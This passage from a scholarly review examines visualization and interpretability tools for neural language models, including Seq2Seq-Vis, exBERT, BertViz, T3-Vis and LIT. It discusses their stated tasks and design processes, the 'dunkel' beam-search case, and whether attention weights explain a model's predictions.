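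The analogy also fits some goals better than others. Testing alternatives (G3) carries over well, and is arguably easier with a network than with a book of rules. Examining the model's decisions (G1) fits less well, because a rule that misfires should not have applied at all, whereas all five stages take part in every translation, good or bad. Connecting decisions to training examples (G2) fits worst. Someone can say which examples prompted a rule, but nobody can look up which training sentences made a network prefer one word to another. Strobelt and colleagues offer similar sentences as a proxy, and acknowledge that they are only a proxy.

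Seq2Seq-Vis describes its design as the result of discussions between experts in machine learning and visualization, who met regularly to try out rough prototypes. Some of these experts may have been the authors themselves, since Gehrmann and Rush belonged to Harvard's language-processing group and Behrisch and Pfister to its visual computing group. Meetings about prototypes can also show that a display is confusing without anyone asking whether its users need the task. The process is therefore better evidence for the interface than for the task list. The team chose its intended users, architects and trainers, from the roles in LSTMVis.

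### Searching the training data and changing the model

For T3, the team ran the model over 50,000 sentences from the training set and stored the vectors. When the analyst enters a sentence, the program finds the twenty stored vectors closest to each new one. Clicking on a vector shows the sentences its neighbours came from, with the matching word highlighted in red, along with their translations. The analyst can move the highlight one word to the right, which is useful for the decoder because its vector at one word mainly matters for the choice of the next.

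The search ranks neighbours by dot product, not by the cosine that exBERT later used, so it favours longer vectors. If the word under study has the vector (3, 4), a stored word with the same vector scores 25, but one at (6, 8) scores 50. The cosine would rate them equal. Coverage is also limited, since the team's largest translation model had 3.96 million training examples and 50,000 sentences would be about one in eighty of those. If a handful of odd sentences caused a recurring error in the model, the program would probably not have stored them.

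T4 led to several ways of changing a translation. The simplest is forced decoding, in which the analyst clicks a word in the list of predictions or types the beginning of a translation, and the search must follow that path before it continues freely. She can also rewrite the source sentence, or click a word in it to see a cloud of words with similar vectors and substitute one of them. To edit the attention, she selects a word in the translation and clicks the source words that should receive more weight, and her weights replace the model's at that position. The program then overlays the old and new results in different colours.

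*Interactive Visualization and Manipulation of Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Lee, Shin and Kim, 2017) had already presented an interface for adjusting both the search tree and the attention in real time, and Strobelt and colleagues say that they followed its approach. So T4 was based partly on existing software, as well as on the analogy with rules.

The designs that the team dropped show more clearly what the meetings contributed. One early version put line plots of the hidden states beside the words, as in LSTMVis. "Domain scientists", whom the paper does not identify, rejected it as too noisy for their goals. Showing the raw hidden states had been the first task on the LSTMVis list, so they were rejecting a task that four of the authors had published themselves. T2 still covers the progression of the vectors, but the final tool reduces each vector to a point on a map and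 joins the points into a path.

The visualization experts next proposed small bars showing how close each word's neighbours were. The bars looked much the same everywhere and did not help anyone form a hypothesis. A third version showed the most likely words at each step as a heat map. The team kept the words but switched to bars whose length gives the probability, because length is easier to judge than shade. They also tried several ways of cutting the map into thumbnails, one for each word. Centring each thumbnail on its own vector made them all look different, so the team settled on a fixed three-by-three grid.

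### The "dunkel" example

The main demonstration follows an invented user, a trainer who has built a German-to-English model on a small data set, IWSLT '14. The model and its mistake are real. The source sentence is "Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird", which should become "The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets". The model instead produces "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets", leaving out "dunkel", which means "dark".

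The trainer first checks the encoder by looking up the neighbours of the vector at "dunkel" (T3). Most come from sentences that use the word in a similar way. A few are odd, such as "db", and might be worth removing from the training data, but she concludes that the encoder is working.

For the decoder, she uses both the map and the neighbour list (T2 and T3). The vectors at "gets" and "streets" lie close together and share neighbours. When she moves the highlight one word to the right, she sees "dark", "darker" and "darkness" as the next words in the neighbours. The decoder seems able to produce the missing word at either point.

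She then checks the attention (T1) and rules it out too. A thick line runs from "gets" to "dunkel", so the model was giving most weight to the right source word when it chose the next word.

The list of predictions (also T1) shows "to" slightly ahead of "dark". Strobelt and colleagues call this a mistake, but they don't blame the prediction stage, because the search is meant to recover from small local mistakes. The trainer then inspects the search tree (T1) and finds that "dark" never appears in it. She clicks on "dark" in the prediction list to force it into the translation (T4), and the model completes the sentence correctly. Strobelt and colleagues conclude that the most likely cause is a beam that was too narrow. In the workshop version, they leave out "most likely" and say that the analyst has identified a search error.

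The search dropped a word that was almost tied for first place, which can happen because the beam compares whole partial translations and keeps only the best K. Suppose K is 2 and the translation up to "gets" has a probability of 0.5. If "to" has a probability of 0.36 as the next word and "dark" has 0.34, the two extended translations score 0.18 and 0.17. A different partial translation with a probability of 0.4 and a next word at 0.6 scores 0.24. The search keeps that translation and the one ending in "to", and drops the one ending in "dark". These figures are invented, but they show how a near-tie could have produced the tree that the trainer saw.

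### Would a wider search have found the right word?

*Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, distinguishes search errors, in which the program fails to find the translation that the model scores highest, from model errors, in which the model gives a higher score to a worse translation. Showing that the search caused the error with "dunkel" would require comparing the model's scores for the two complete sentences.

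In the invented example, suppose the rest of the sentence has a probability of 0.5 after "dark" and 0.4 after "to". From that point on, the correct translation scores 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.17 and the wrong one scores 0.36 × 0.4 = 0.144. The model gives the correct translation a higher probability, but the search failed to find it. If the rest of the sentence instead has a probability of 0.6 after "to", the wrong translation scores 0.216. The search then returned the translation with the higher probability, and a wider beam would not have helped. The forced translation looks the same in both cases. It shows that the model can finish the sentence properly once someone has supplied "dark", but not whether the model scores that translation above the wrong one.

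Strobelt and colleagues assert that "dark" leads to a more probable sentence overall, but they don't report the two sentences' total probabilities. Those totals matter because the correct translation is one word longer than the wrong one, and each additional word lowers the product of the word probabilities unless the program corrects for length. The comparison would fit easily within T4, since the model has to compute these probabilities anyway. Rerunning the search with a larger K would also have been informative, since the paper says only that a larger K would "probably" have let the model consider "dark".

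Later work on search errors makes the diagnosis less certain. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) gives a method for finding the translation that a model scores highest. It explores possible translations one branch at a time and abandons a branch once its score falls below that of the best complete translation so far. This is safe because adding a word can only lower the score. In a test on 2,169 English sentences translated into German, ordinary search with a beam of 10 missed the highest-scoring translation for 57.7 per cent of the sentences, and a recurrent model of the kind then common did about as badly. The translations were still decent, because the highest-scoring translation was empty for more than half of the sentences.

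The search thus often misses the highest-scoring translation, and the result is often better for it. Showing that this had happened would not tell the trainer why "dark" was lost. She would need to know that the model had scored a translation containing "dark" above the one she got. For about half of their sentences, Stahlberg and Byrne also looked for the highest-scoring translation of the same length as the one the ordinary search had found. Average quality did not improve. This suggests that the search seldom misses anything that matters among translations of similar length, so a model error is the more natural first guess.

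Their models translated into German, while the trainer's translated from it. For German to English, *Jam or Cream First?* (2022) reports a much lower rate of search errors, around 20 per cent, but this hardly fell even with very large beams, so a wider beam does not reliably fix them in that direction either. It can also make translations worse. In the survey's example, quality peaked at a beam of 10 and then declined as the translations became too short. A trainer who widened the beam for every sentence because of "dunkel" might well end up with a worse system.

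The attention step has a similar weakness, since a thick line shows that a source word received a lot of weight but not how that weight affected the translation. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this on German-English data from the same IWSLT '14 collection, with a recurrent model built in OpenNMT, the software that Seq2Seq-Vis uses. At each word of a translation, they shuffled the attention weights, made them equal or removed the largest, so that the most heavily weighted source word no longer outweighed the others. They then checked whether the model still produced the same word. At least one of these changes left the word the same for 68 per cent of function words, such as "the" and "to", and for 21 per cent of content words.

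Attention usually matters for content words such as "dark". But the model produced "to", which it might have chosen from the English context alone, wherever the attention pointed. A better test would be to move still more weight onto "dunkel" and see whether "dark" becomes more probable than "to". The tool makes this possible (T4), but the trainer in the example only looks at the lines. Moradi and colleagues found attention very unreliable as an explanation for the marker that ends a sentence, which the model still produced 94 per cent of the time after their changes. They advise against using attention to work out why a translation stopped too early.

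The neighbour checks can also catch a gross failure without ruling out a subtle one. An encoder vector surrounded by other uses of "dunkel" still identifies the word, but it may lack something the decoder needs. The method works by elimination, so the trainer blames the search because the other four stages passed their tests, none of which was very demanding. She still gets a local repair and a well-described case for her list of bugs, which are useful even if she has misjudged the cause.

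### Dates and summaries

Strobelt and colleagues also produced the remaining examples themselves. In one, a model converts dates such as "March 21, 2000" into a standard numerical format, a toy problem that developers use to check that a model works at all. They compared March with May (T4). The attention fell on the letters "r" and "c" for March and on "y" for May, which makes sense because both months begin with "Ma". After the first two letters of "May", the neighbours came almost equally from the two months (T3), as expected of a model that cannot yet distinguish them.

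The summarization example uses a newspaper sentence in which a Russian minister calls for a joint front against terrorism. By clicking on different predicted words (T4), the authors obtained summaries of between five and thirteen words. When they replaced "for" with "on", the model inserted "on world leaders", which kept the sentence grammatical. The authors responded to these results by adding output-length controls to the underlying software. The two examples support T5, since neither involves translating between languages.

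Another example, on a large translation model, includes an under-trained system that repeats itself, writing "in Stuttgart in Stuttgart". On the map, the decoder's path returns to nearly the same place (T2). Forcing a different word avoids the problem in that sentence but doesn't fix the model, and the same is true of every repair in the paper. T3 includes adjusting training among its purposes, but none of the examples shows this, whereas the RNNVis team did retrain a faulty network.

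### After the release

Two months after releasing Seq2Seq-Vis, Strobelt and colleagues reported more than 5,500 page views and 156 stars on GitHub. LSTMVis had drawn about as many visitors in one week. The team had not observed anyone using Seq2Seq-Vis and left that to future work. When VentureBeat asked who was interested, Strobelt said that IBM was discussing how it might use the tool internally.

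The most frequent request was for support of other machine-learning frameworks, the software in which people build their models. T4 had made the tool dependent on OpenNMT, a free translation toolkit, because the team had to modify it and connect their interface directly to it to force words and edit attention. LSTMVis had avoided such a dependence by reading exported files, so it worked with any recurrent network. The new T5 calls for a common interface for different problems, such as translation and summarization, but not for different software, so users were in effect asking for the return of the old T5.

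One such request, OpenNMT's *Compatibility with Visualization Tool SeqtoSeq Vis /LSTMVis* (2019), survives in full. In August 2019, someone who had trained models in a sister version of OpenNMT asked how to view them in Seq2Seq-Vis or LSTMVis, and feared they might have to rerun all their experiments in the other version. A public list of unresolved issues still shows the request as open. Even someone already using a version of OpenNMT, then, could be unable to use the tools.

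The team planned to distribute Seq2Seq-Vis as OpenNMT's default visual display. Gehrmann and Rush were well placed to arrange this, as leading contributors to the toolkit's main version, OpenNMT-py, but the team seem not to have done so. A copy of the project's front page in ecosyste.ms' *opennmt-py* covers installation, tutorials and large language models, but not Seq2Seq-Vis or any other tool for looking inside a model. The full documentation may mention the display, and an earlier release could have included it for a time. The maintainers have since stopped actively supporting OpenNMT-py and moved on to a successor called Eole.

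No published study has surfaced in which outsiders used Seq2Seq-Vis to debug their own models, though a paper that mentioned such use in one sentence would be easy to miss. Later researchers mostly treat it as a design to build on. *Revealing the Unwritten* (2023) places it in a series of tools that display the search tree and let people change it. One of these is GenNI, by Strobelt and others, in which users constrain the tree to steer the model's output. The Language Interpretability Tool's designers also repeated Seq2Seq-Vis's debugging steps in 2020. This suggests that the operations appealed to other tool builders, but it doesn't show that people training translation models wanted them.

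The most direct criticism of Seq2Seq-Vis came from Munz, Väth and colleagues (2021), who presented a rival tool, NMTVis, in *Visual-Interactive Neural Machine Translation*. They object that Seq2Seq-Vis handles one sentence at a time and gives no way to improve the model afterwards. NMTVis is for translators and students who need to translate a whole document correctly. It ranks sentences by measures such as the model's confidence, so that users can find the doubtful ones to inspect. After users correct some sentences, NMTVis trains the model further on the corrections and translates the document again. This provides the adjustment to training mentioned in T3. Munz and colleagues agreed on their requirements in meetings with translation experts who were also co-authors, so their list has much the same weakness as the one for RNNVis.

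NMTVis also gives some idea of how well the five stages applied once transformers replaced recurrent models. Strobelt and colleagues had said that their approach supported every kind of encoder, including transformers. Forced decoding needs only the model's next-word probabilities, and the neighbour search needs only vectors, so both work with transformers. The attention display is harder to adapt because it was designed for one set of weights per translated word, running from the target sentence to the source. A transformer has many attention heads, and a large share of them connect words within the same sentence. Munz and colleagues extended their tool to transformers by showing only the part of the attention that aligned the two languages, much as in the older models. In models like GPT-2, which have no separate encoder, even that part does not exist, so only the decoding, prediction and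 search stages still apply.

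## exBERT and other tools for transformers, 2019–2024

When transformers replaced recurrent networks, analysts could examine attention heads. Some heads follow recognizable grammatical patterns without being trained to. exBERT displays attention heads together with the model's vectors. Hoover and colleagues posted a preprint about it in 2019 and published a revised version in 2020 as a demonstration paper at a language-processing conference. Neither version has numbered goals or tasks like those for LSTMVis and Seq2Seq-Vis.

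### The purposes of exBERT

A reader therefore has to infer exBERT's purposes from the running text. In the 2020 version, Hoover and colleagues seem to describe three, though they do not number or separate them. The first is to form hypotheses about how a model works internally. They point out that once researchers have run the standard tests of grammatical knowledge, it is hard to think of new ones, and they expect an interactive display to help. The second is to replicate published findings about attention heads, especially those of Clark and colleagues, who worked out in 2019 which heads in BERT follow which grammatical relations. The third is to extend such findings to models that nobody has examined yet.

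The claim about replication first appears in the 2020 version. In the preprint, Hoover and colleagues compare a few of their results with those of Clark's team, but they describe the tool as a way to gain an intuition for a model's reasoning and test hypotheses quickly. They already say that it works with any transformer, but they examine only BERT. The 2020 version adds a case study of GPT-2. So the team may have built the tool for other purposes and found later that it could be used for replication.

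Neither version mentions interviews or meetings with prospective users, though the preprint thanks Jesse Vig for feedback. Vig had built BertViz, which he presented in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) and which partly inspired the project. He had also published research on attention, so he was arguably a prospective user as well.

### Searching by word and by head

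exBERT's Attention View prints the sentence twice, in two columns, and draws curves from each word on the left to the words it attends to on the right. It needs two copies because attention has a direction: "in" may give "garden" a large weight while "garden" gives "in" almost none. The analyst chooses a layer and one or more heads. When she hovers over a word, the program hides the other curves and lists what the model would predict there. She can also hide the special markers that BERT adds at the start and end of its input. These often receive most of the attention and seem to give a head a way of doing nothing.

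The Corpus View helps the analyst find out what a vector contains. It runs the same kind of neighbour search as Seq2Seq-Vis, but over an annotated text, such as *The Wizard of Oz*, in which every word is stored with its vectors at every layer, its part of speech and its grammatical role. It shows the 50 closest matches in their sentences. One histogram counts the labels of the matches, and another counts the labels of the words they attend to most. For GPT-2, which predicts the next word, the program summarizes the labels of the word after each match instead.

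She can also search by head. Each head in a layer produces its own vector, and the layer then mixes these into one. exBERT stores the vectors before this mixing, scales each to a length of one, and joins them end to end. In the query, it sets the vectors of the heads she has not selected to zero.

Suppose a layer has two heads, whose scaled vectors for the selected word are (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). Stored word A has (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), which gives cosines of 1 and 0. Stored word B has (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), which gives cosines of 0.96 and 1. With both heads selected, the score is the average of the two cosines, 0.5 for A and 0.98 for B, so B ranks first. With only the first head selected, A ranks first. Without the scaling, a head with long vectors would dominate every search.

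The corpus search takes much more work to set up than the attention display. According to the instructions that Hoover and colleagues published with the code, the attention display works immediately with most common transformers, and some model pages on the sharing site Hugging Face included it. The corpus search needs an English text, a lot of preprocessing and possibly many gigabytes of storage. To search by head, the user may also have to modify the model's own code. These requirements make it harder to use exBERT for the purpose of extending findings to new models. Hoover and colleagues built exBERT because they thought that reading attention without knowing what the attended vectors contain could mislead people, but someone with a new model sees only the attention until they do this extra work.

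### "Escape" and the nurse

BERT learned language by filling in masked words. The vector at a masked position starts with no information about the missing word, so whatever it contains later must come from the rest of the sentence. In both versions of the paper, the team masks "escape" in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city" and follows that vector through the layers. The team uses this example mainly to form hypotheses.

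At layer 1, the nearest neighbours are mostly punctuation and words like "the", which are common everywhere, so the team concludes that the vector holds nothing useful yet. In the 2020 version, the neighbours still have little to do with verbs at layer 6 but are clearly verbs by layer 9. The preprint places the change at layer 6. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since the preprint numbers layers from zero and the later version seems to number them from one, which would make the preprint's layer 6 the seventh. But neither version specifies how many of the fifty neighbours must be verbs for the change to count, so locating it depends on each reader's judgement of the histogram.

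Searching by head finds verbs earlier than searching by the layer's vector does. In the preprint, Hoover and colleagues also describe a search at layer 5 for what links the masked verb to its direct object, "din". With all the heads selected, 18 of the 50 matches showed this link, but no single head showed it alone. Searching with the six heads that attended most to "din" mostly found objects of prepositions. Searching with heads 6 and 9 together did find direct objects, though it confused them with determiners.

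This is an unusually frank record of how someone uses such a tool, including a reasonable guess that failed. It also shows how easily the search can mislead. Twelve heads can be combined in 4,095 ways, and with only fifty neighbours, some combination will probably seem to track almost any relation. The preprint doesn't give the share of direct objects in the whole book, which a reader would need to judge the figure of 18.

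For replication, the 2020 version shows three heads in BERT. One connects the masked verb to the "to" before it, and another connects prepositions to their objects. For both, the corpus search found other sentences with the same pattern. The third head links "she" and "her" to "Kim", but the search could not confirm this pattern because the annotations don't record whom each pronoun refers to. exBERT can therefore reproduce some of what Clark's team found if the analyst already knows which heads to inspect, but it does not rank the 144 heads or otherwise suggest where to start.

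The team then used the same method to look for similar heads in GPT-2. They found several that respond to auxiliaries, though the ones in early layers also respond to "to" as a preposition, and so seem to respond to the word more than its role. GPT-2 cannot attend to later words, so a head that links a preposition to the object after it is harder to find.

The other GPT-2 example concerns gender bias. Hoover and colleagues enter "The man visited the nurse and told him to attend to his patients" and look at what the model predicts after "told". It gives "her" a 90 per cent probability and "him" 6 per cent. When they replace "nurse" with "doctor", "him" rises to 68 per cent and "her" falls to 18 per cent. Changing one word reverses the prediction, which is good evidence of a stereotype, at least for this sentence. They don't report the result with a woman as the visitor, which would help show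 how much of the effect comes from the man.

This example tests the model for a fault, which fits none of the three purposes well, though it could at most count as extending a known finding about bias. It also makes no use of the neighbour search or the heads, and a plain list of the model's predictions would have been enough. The team notes that the attention in the last three layers looked much the same for both sentences, so an analyst who relied on it would have missed the difference.

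Hoover and colleagues concede that a few neighbours of one word may not show how a head behaves in general. They recommend using exBERT to narrow down and refine hypotheses, then testing them statistically over many sentences. Strobelt and Gehrmann did something similar for LSTMVis by plotting every noun phrase and verb phrase in the annotated text. The exBERT paper includes no such check, so all its findings are still hypotheses.

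### BertViz

BertViz has no task list either. Vig presents three views of attention and gives one use case for each: detecting bias, locating relevant heads, and linking neurons to behaviour. The use cases match the views so neatly that they look more like illustrations of the interface than tasks he designed it for. He extended an existing tool by Llion Jones, which showed the heads of one layer at a time, and doesn't mention consulting users.

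Vig's bias example is also about doctors and nurses. He gave GPT-2 the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by either "She" or "He", and the model continued as if "She" were the nurse and "He" the doctor. In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". Vig suggests that the tool revealed a possible source of the bias. The exBERT paper reports no such difference in the last three layers for its own sentences. Both observations can be true, since they concern different sentences and perhaps different layers, but they show that an analyst's conclusions can depend heavily on which head they inspect.

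To help analysts choose which heads to examine, BertViz shows every head as a thumbnail in one view. For a large version of BERT, with 24 layers of 16 heads, that makes 384 thumbnails. In Vig's example, a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Heads that compare the sentences produce a cross-hatched pattern, so an analyst can spot them at a glance and enlarge them.

The third view shows how a head computes its attention weights. The head gives each word a query vector and a key vector, and the weight from one word to another depends on the dot product of the first word's query and the second word's key. In one GPT-2 head, attention fell off steadily with distance. Vig saw that the queries were nearly the same for every word, so the pattern hardly depended on the text, and that a few numbers in the vectors accounted for most of the decline. He proposes changing these numbers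 to control how far back the model attends, for example further in a scientific text than in a children's story. He didn't test this, and BertViz had no way to change the numbers, so their effect remains a hypothesis.

### Tools with objectives, requirements or questions

DeRose, Wang and Berger (2020) list two objectives and three tasks in *Attention Flows*. They study fine-tuning, in which developers train a general model further for a particular job, such as deciding whether one sentence answers the question in another. BERT bases such a decision on the final vector of the marker at the start of its input. The objectives are to understand how attention leads to the decision (O1) and what fine-tuning changed (O2). Three tasks follow from these: tracing attention through the layers (T1), finding out what the heads do (T2), and comparing the general model with the fine-tuned one (T3).

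The interface follows the tasks closely. The program starts from the marker in the last layer, keeps every word that the marker weights above a chosen threshold, and then repeats this in the preceding layer for each word it kept. It draws the result as rings around the marker, with a different colour for each model.

DeRose and colleagues derive all this by argument. They reason that BERT reaches its decision through many heads and layers, while earlier tools such as exBERT and BertViz show only individual heads or layers. This fairly describes a gap in the tools, but they don't report asking anyone whether it mattered. Afterwards they collected feedback from three language-processing researchers and seven people recruited online, who explored sentences that the team had chosen and filled in a survey. One researcher found the central display rather complex. Another wanted to compare models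 in general, which goes beyond T3. All seven online participants found that the fine-tuned model attended better to relevant details, but this is weak evidence if they knew which model was which. RNNVis's interviewees, by contrast, had to guess which network performed better.

Wang, Turko and Chau (2021) list no goals or tasks for *Dodrio*, saying only that they wanted to help researchers and practitioners compare attention with linguistic knowledge. Their main addition is a map of all the attention heads, coloured by how well each follows grammar or meaning and sized by importance. The map gives analysts a starting point, which exBERT lacks. They evaluated *Dodrio* with three case studies of their own and planned a user study.

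Their measure of importance is questionable, however. They define a head's importance as the largest weight it gives to any word, averaged over many sentences. All the heads in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, scored close to one, and the team describes them all as important. But a head that puts all its weight on an end marker would also score one, and the exBERT paper describes this behaviour as a way of doing nothing. The measure shows how concentrated a head's attention is, but testing whether the model needs the head would require removing it.

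Li, Xiao and colleagues (2021) designed *T3-Vis* for people who fine-tune transformers. Their task analysis is the fullest of any tool in this group. Following Munzner's nested model, they interviewed five language-processing researchers, reviewed the literature, and arrived at five requirements and nine tasks. They phrase the tasks as questions. One is "Are there mislabeled examples in the dataset?" (T8), and another is about how removing attention heads affects the model (T5).

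The question about mislabeled examples expresses a goal in the user's own language, which is rare in these lists. The requirements are less convincing because most of them only name something a program could display, such as hidden states or attention. This may be partly because the team asked the researchers what information they would like to see if they had a visualization tool, which probably leads people to name things to display. Asking how they had last tracked down a fault might have produced different answers.

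Twenty researchers then watched a demonstration of T3-Vis and commented on it, but did not use it. Members of the team's own research group did use it, for two case studies. In one, they looked for errors in a model that sorts questions by topic, and found two problems that someone training the model could act on. Examples far from the correct clusters were often mislabeled (T8), and the model had classified a text about jobs in Michigan as sport because it mentioned hockey and football players.

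Some of the same people later built a tool for models that generate text. In *Visual Analytics for Generative Transformer Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) pose two "key questions" but list no requirements. They ask how much each component contributes to the output and whether the model focuses on specific parts of the input, but don't say where these questions came from. The first resembles T4 in T3-Vis (which heads matter) and the second is almost the same as T7, so both may have come from the earlier interviews.

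The evaluation consists of three case studies by the team. In the most practical one, they examine a summarization model that tends to invent details, such as adding a first name to a surname. When the model invented details, its output depended more on words like "the", and the influence of the input was spread more evenly across its words. The team suggests using these patterns to filter out doubtful names, but doesn't test how many correct names the filter would also remove.

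In *KnowledgeVIS*, Coscia and Endert (2024) focus on a model's predictions rather than its internals. The analyst writes sentences with a blank, varies the subject, and compares the words that BERT or a similar model puts in the blank. They set out four design challenges (C1 to C4): writing good prompts, testing several at once, probing different kinds of association, and finding patterns in many predictions. From these they derive three design goals (G1 to G3): a clear way to enter prompts, useful groupings, and views that encourage discovery. They use published research to justify the challenges. They then interviewed six academic language-processing researchers and engineers before and after each explored the finished tool.

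Some of the six participants wrote their own prompts to pursue questions the designers hadn't set. One typed "A [subject] a day keeps the _ away" and tried different fruits. Apples and bananas led to words like "gospel" and "wine", and durians to "demons" and "plagues". The participant suspected that the models had seen too few sentences about durians. Participants' use of their own prompts is better evidence for C1 and C2 than any demonstration by the designers could be, though a single session cannot show whether anyone would come back to the tool. Another participant warned that one of the plots could make accidental associations stand out.

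### Does the type of paper explain the missing lists?

Language-processing conferences publish short system papers, while visualization journals publish long ones and expect a section on tasks. The exBERT and BertViz papers are short conference papers. If length and venue explained why only some papers list analyst tasks, the lists should appear in the long papers but not the short ones.

| Tool | Paper | What it states | Stated source | Evaluation |
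|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertViz | Short | Three use cases | None | Author's examples |
| exBERT | Short | No list | None | Authors' examples |
| Attention Flows | Long | Two objectives, three tasks | Argument from BERT's design | Authors' examples, survey of ten people |
| Dodrio | Short | No list | None | Authors' examples |
| T3-Vis | Short | Five requirements, nine tasks | Five interviews, literature | Focus group of 20, two case studies |
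| Generative framework, 2023 | Short | Two questions | None | Authors' examples |
| KnowledgeVIS | Long | Four challenges, three goals | Literature | Authors' examples, six experts |

The pattern mostly holds, and another project by members of the exBERT team supports it. Strobelt and Hoover both worked on PromptIDE, a tool for testing different wordings of a prompt. *Interactive and Visual Prompt Engineering for Ad-hoc Task Adaptation* (Strobelt, Webson and colleagues, 2022) is a long paper in the format of a visualization journal. It lists four goals and four tasks, with each task labeled by the goals it serves. Strobelt and Hoover's exBERT paper, from two years earlier, was short and had no such list.

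T3-Vis is the exception. Its requirements take up a few paragraphs and its nine tasks fit into one table, so length alone does not explain why the other papers omit a task list. The 2023 framework paper is about as short and shares its first author, but has only the two questions. Venue convention is therefore a better explanation than page count, though seven papers are not many to go on. If that is right, the missing list in the exBERT paper is weak evidence that the team had not thought about tasks, since they may well have done so and had no reason to print the result.

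A published list of tasks doesn't mean that anyone consulted users. For PromptIDE, Strobelt and colleagues talked to the language researchers on their own team and imagined how a journalist and a financial analyst would work with the tool. *AttentionViz* (2023), which presents another tool for exploring attention, lists four tasks and traces one of them to two experts, E1 and E4, who wanted to understand how queries and keys interact. The requirements for T3-Vis came from interviews and the literature, but the paper doesn't specify which came from which.

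### Does attention explain a prediction?

Most of these tools are useful only if analysts can learn something from attention weights. In 2019 Jain and Wallace challenged this in *Attention is not Explanation*, and Wiegreffe and Pinter responded with *Attention is not not Explanation*. Most of the tool papers cite the dispute. Vig, for instance, accepts that attention may be of limited value for explaining individual predictions.

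As in Moradi and colleagues' tests on translation models, a word's attention weight doesn't show how much effect the word has. An attention head multiplies each weight by a vector called the value, which it computes from the attended word. Suppose a head gives one word a weight of 0.8 and its value is (0.1, 0), while another word has a weight of 0.2 and a value of (1, 0). The first contributes (0.08, 0) and the second (0.2, 0), so the second contributes two and a half times as much with a quarter of the weight. BertViz shows the weights but not the values, which Vig hoped to add later. Even the product of weight and value doesn't show how later layers use it.

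Another difficulty is that the vectors in later layers mix information from many words. A curve to "garden" in layer 10 leads to the vector at that position, which may by then contain little about gardens. DeRose and colleagues discuss research by Brunner and others that makes this point, but disagree with it for sentence pairs. They observed that, even in late layers, the fine-tuned model attended to the words that distinguished the two sentences, and concluded that these words had kept their identity. But their display labels each vector with the word at its position, whatever the vector contains. The display would look the same if the words had lost their identity, so the argument is circular.

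How much this matters depends on the goal. The exBERT team's claim that a certain head connects prepositions to their objects describes where the weights go, so its truth doesn't depend on whether the head affects any prediction. Wang and colleagues defend attention on similar grounds, citing later research that found it informative about what models have learned. That is a reasonable defence of Dodrio, but it does not answer the original objection, which was about predictions. The objection is more serious for Attention Flows, because O1 is to understand how attention leads to a decision. DeRose and colleagues point out that the usual alternative, measuring how sensitive the output is to each word, makes little sense for a model not yet trained to make the decision. This may be a good reason to avoid the alternative, but it doesn't make attention more reliable.

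The other teams responded by changing their tools. Hoover and colleagues added the neighbour search, which helps with the second difficulty because it shows what the attended vectors resemble. Li and colleagues gave T3-Vis two methods for estimating how much each input word matters to a prediction, and an option to remove heads. The 2023 framework estimates a head's importance from how strongly the output responds to changes in its weights, which is closer to measuring the head's effect than Dodrio's measure is. Coscia and Endert cite the dispute as a reason to study models from the outside. Comparing predictions, as in the nurse example, avoids both difficulties but doesn't show an analyst how the model arrived at "her".

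### What later papers record

exBERT's presence on Hugging Face put its attention display in front of many people who were choosing a model, but leaves no record of what they did with it. The later tool papers mostly cite exBERT and BertViz as designs to improve on, and don't always describe them accurately. Wang and colleagues include exBERT among tools that show attention without connecting it to linguistic knowledge, although its histograms count parts of speech and grammatical roles. In 2023, Li and colleagues described BertViz as a tool for models that encode text, with exBERT as its extension, and said that models like GPT-2 had received little attention. Both tools had been demonstrated on GPT-2.

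The same paper cites the most concrete benefit of reading attention reported for any of these tools. In 2022, in work on summarization and dividing texts into topics, several of T3-Vis's developers found regular patterns in a model's attention, built them in as fixed weights, and reported that performance improved. In T3-Vis's summarization case study, the group had already noticed that words in the important heads attended to other occurrences of the same word, to words in the same sentence, or to their neighbours. Li and colleagues do not say which program the team used to find the patterns. Still, the result is stronger than a case study, because performance gains can be measured without settling whether attention explains anything.

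## The Language Interpretability Tool: user journeys in place of a task list, 2020 onwards

Most of the tools described so far work with one family of models, so an analyst who moves from a classifier to a summarization system has to start again with different software. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020), in *The Language Interpretability Tool*, point out that switching tools, or adapting a method from someone's research code, can take days. Their program, LIT, puts many methods on one browser page and works with classifiers, translation and summarization systems, and most other models that process text. Gehrmann, a co-author, had worked on LSTMVis, Seq2Seq-Vis and exBERT, and several other co-authors had built Google's What-If Tool, a similar program for models in general.

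Tenney and colleagues designed LIT around three questions: why a model made a particular prediction, when it does badly, and how its output changes if someone alters the input in a controlled way. These are goals, since a person could ask them without having any software in mind. The team does not go on to derive tasks from them. Instead it describes six "user journeys", which are typical courses of action through the interface:

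| Journey | What the user does | Main displays and controls in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| J1 | Explores the dataset | Data table, map of embeddings |
| J2 | Finds interesting examples and saves them | Confusion matrix, map of embeddings, plot of scores |
| J3 | Explains the model's behaviour on one example | Salience maps, attention display |
| J4 | Generates new examples | Editor, automatic generators |
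| J5 | Compares two models, or two examples, side by side | Duplicated displays |
| J6 | Computes metrics for the dataset or part of it | Metrics table |

An embedding is a vector the model computes for a piece of text, and the map places examples with similar embeddings close together. A confusion matrix counts how often the model mistakes one class for another. A salience map colours each word by its estimated importance to the prediction. The automatic generators change existing sentences, for instance by replacing "great" with "terrible", or by translating a sentence into another language and back to paraphrase it.

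Tenney and colleagues also state five design principles. LIT should be flexible enough for many kinds of language task, extensible so that people can adapt it to new ways of working, and modular, with simple, self-contained parts. It should also be "framework agnostic", accepting any model that runs from Python, and easy to use, with little code needed to add a model. All five describe the software rather than the analyst, as does the last item on the LSTMVis list, which was to have one interface for every recurrent network.

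### Can a user journey fail?

The LSTMVis team set out to support comparison between models but provided little for it, which a reader can see by comparing the tool's task list with its interface. LIT would find it much harder to fall short of its user journeys, because each one describes a route through displays that the team had already built. J2 gives three ways to find interesting examples, each corresponding to a display that lets the user select points. The description of J6 begins with what the program does rather than what the user does ("LIT calculates and displays metrics"), and any version of LIT with a metrics table supports it.

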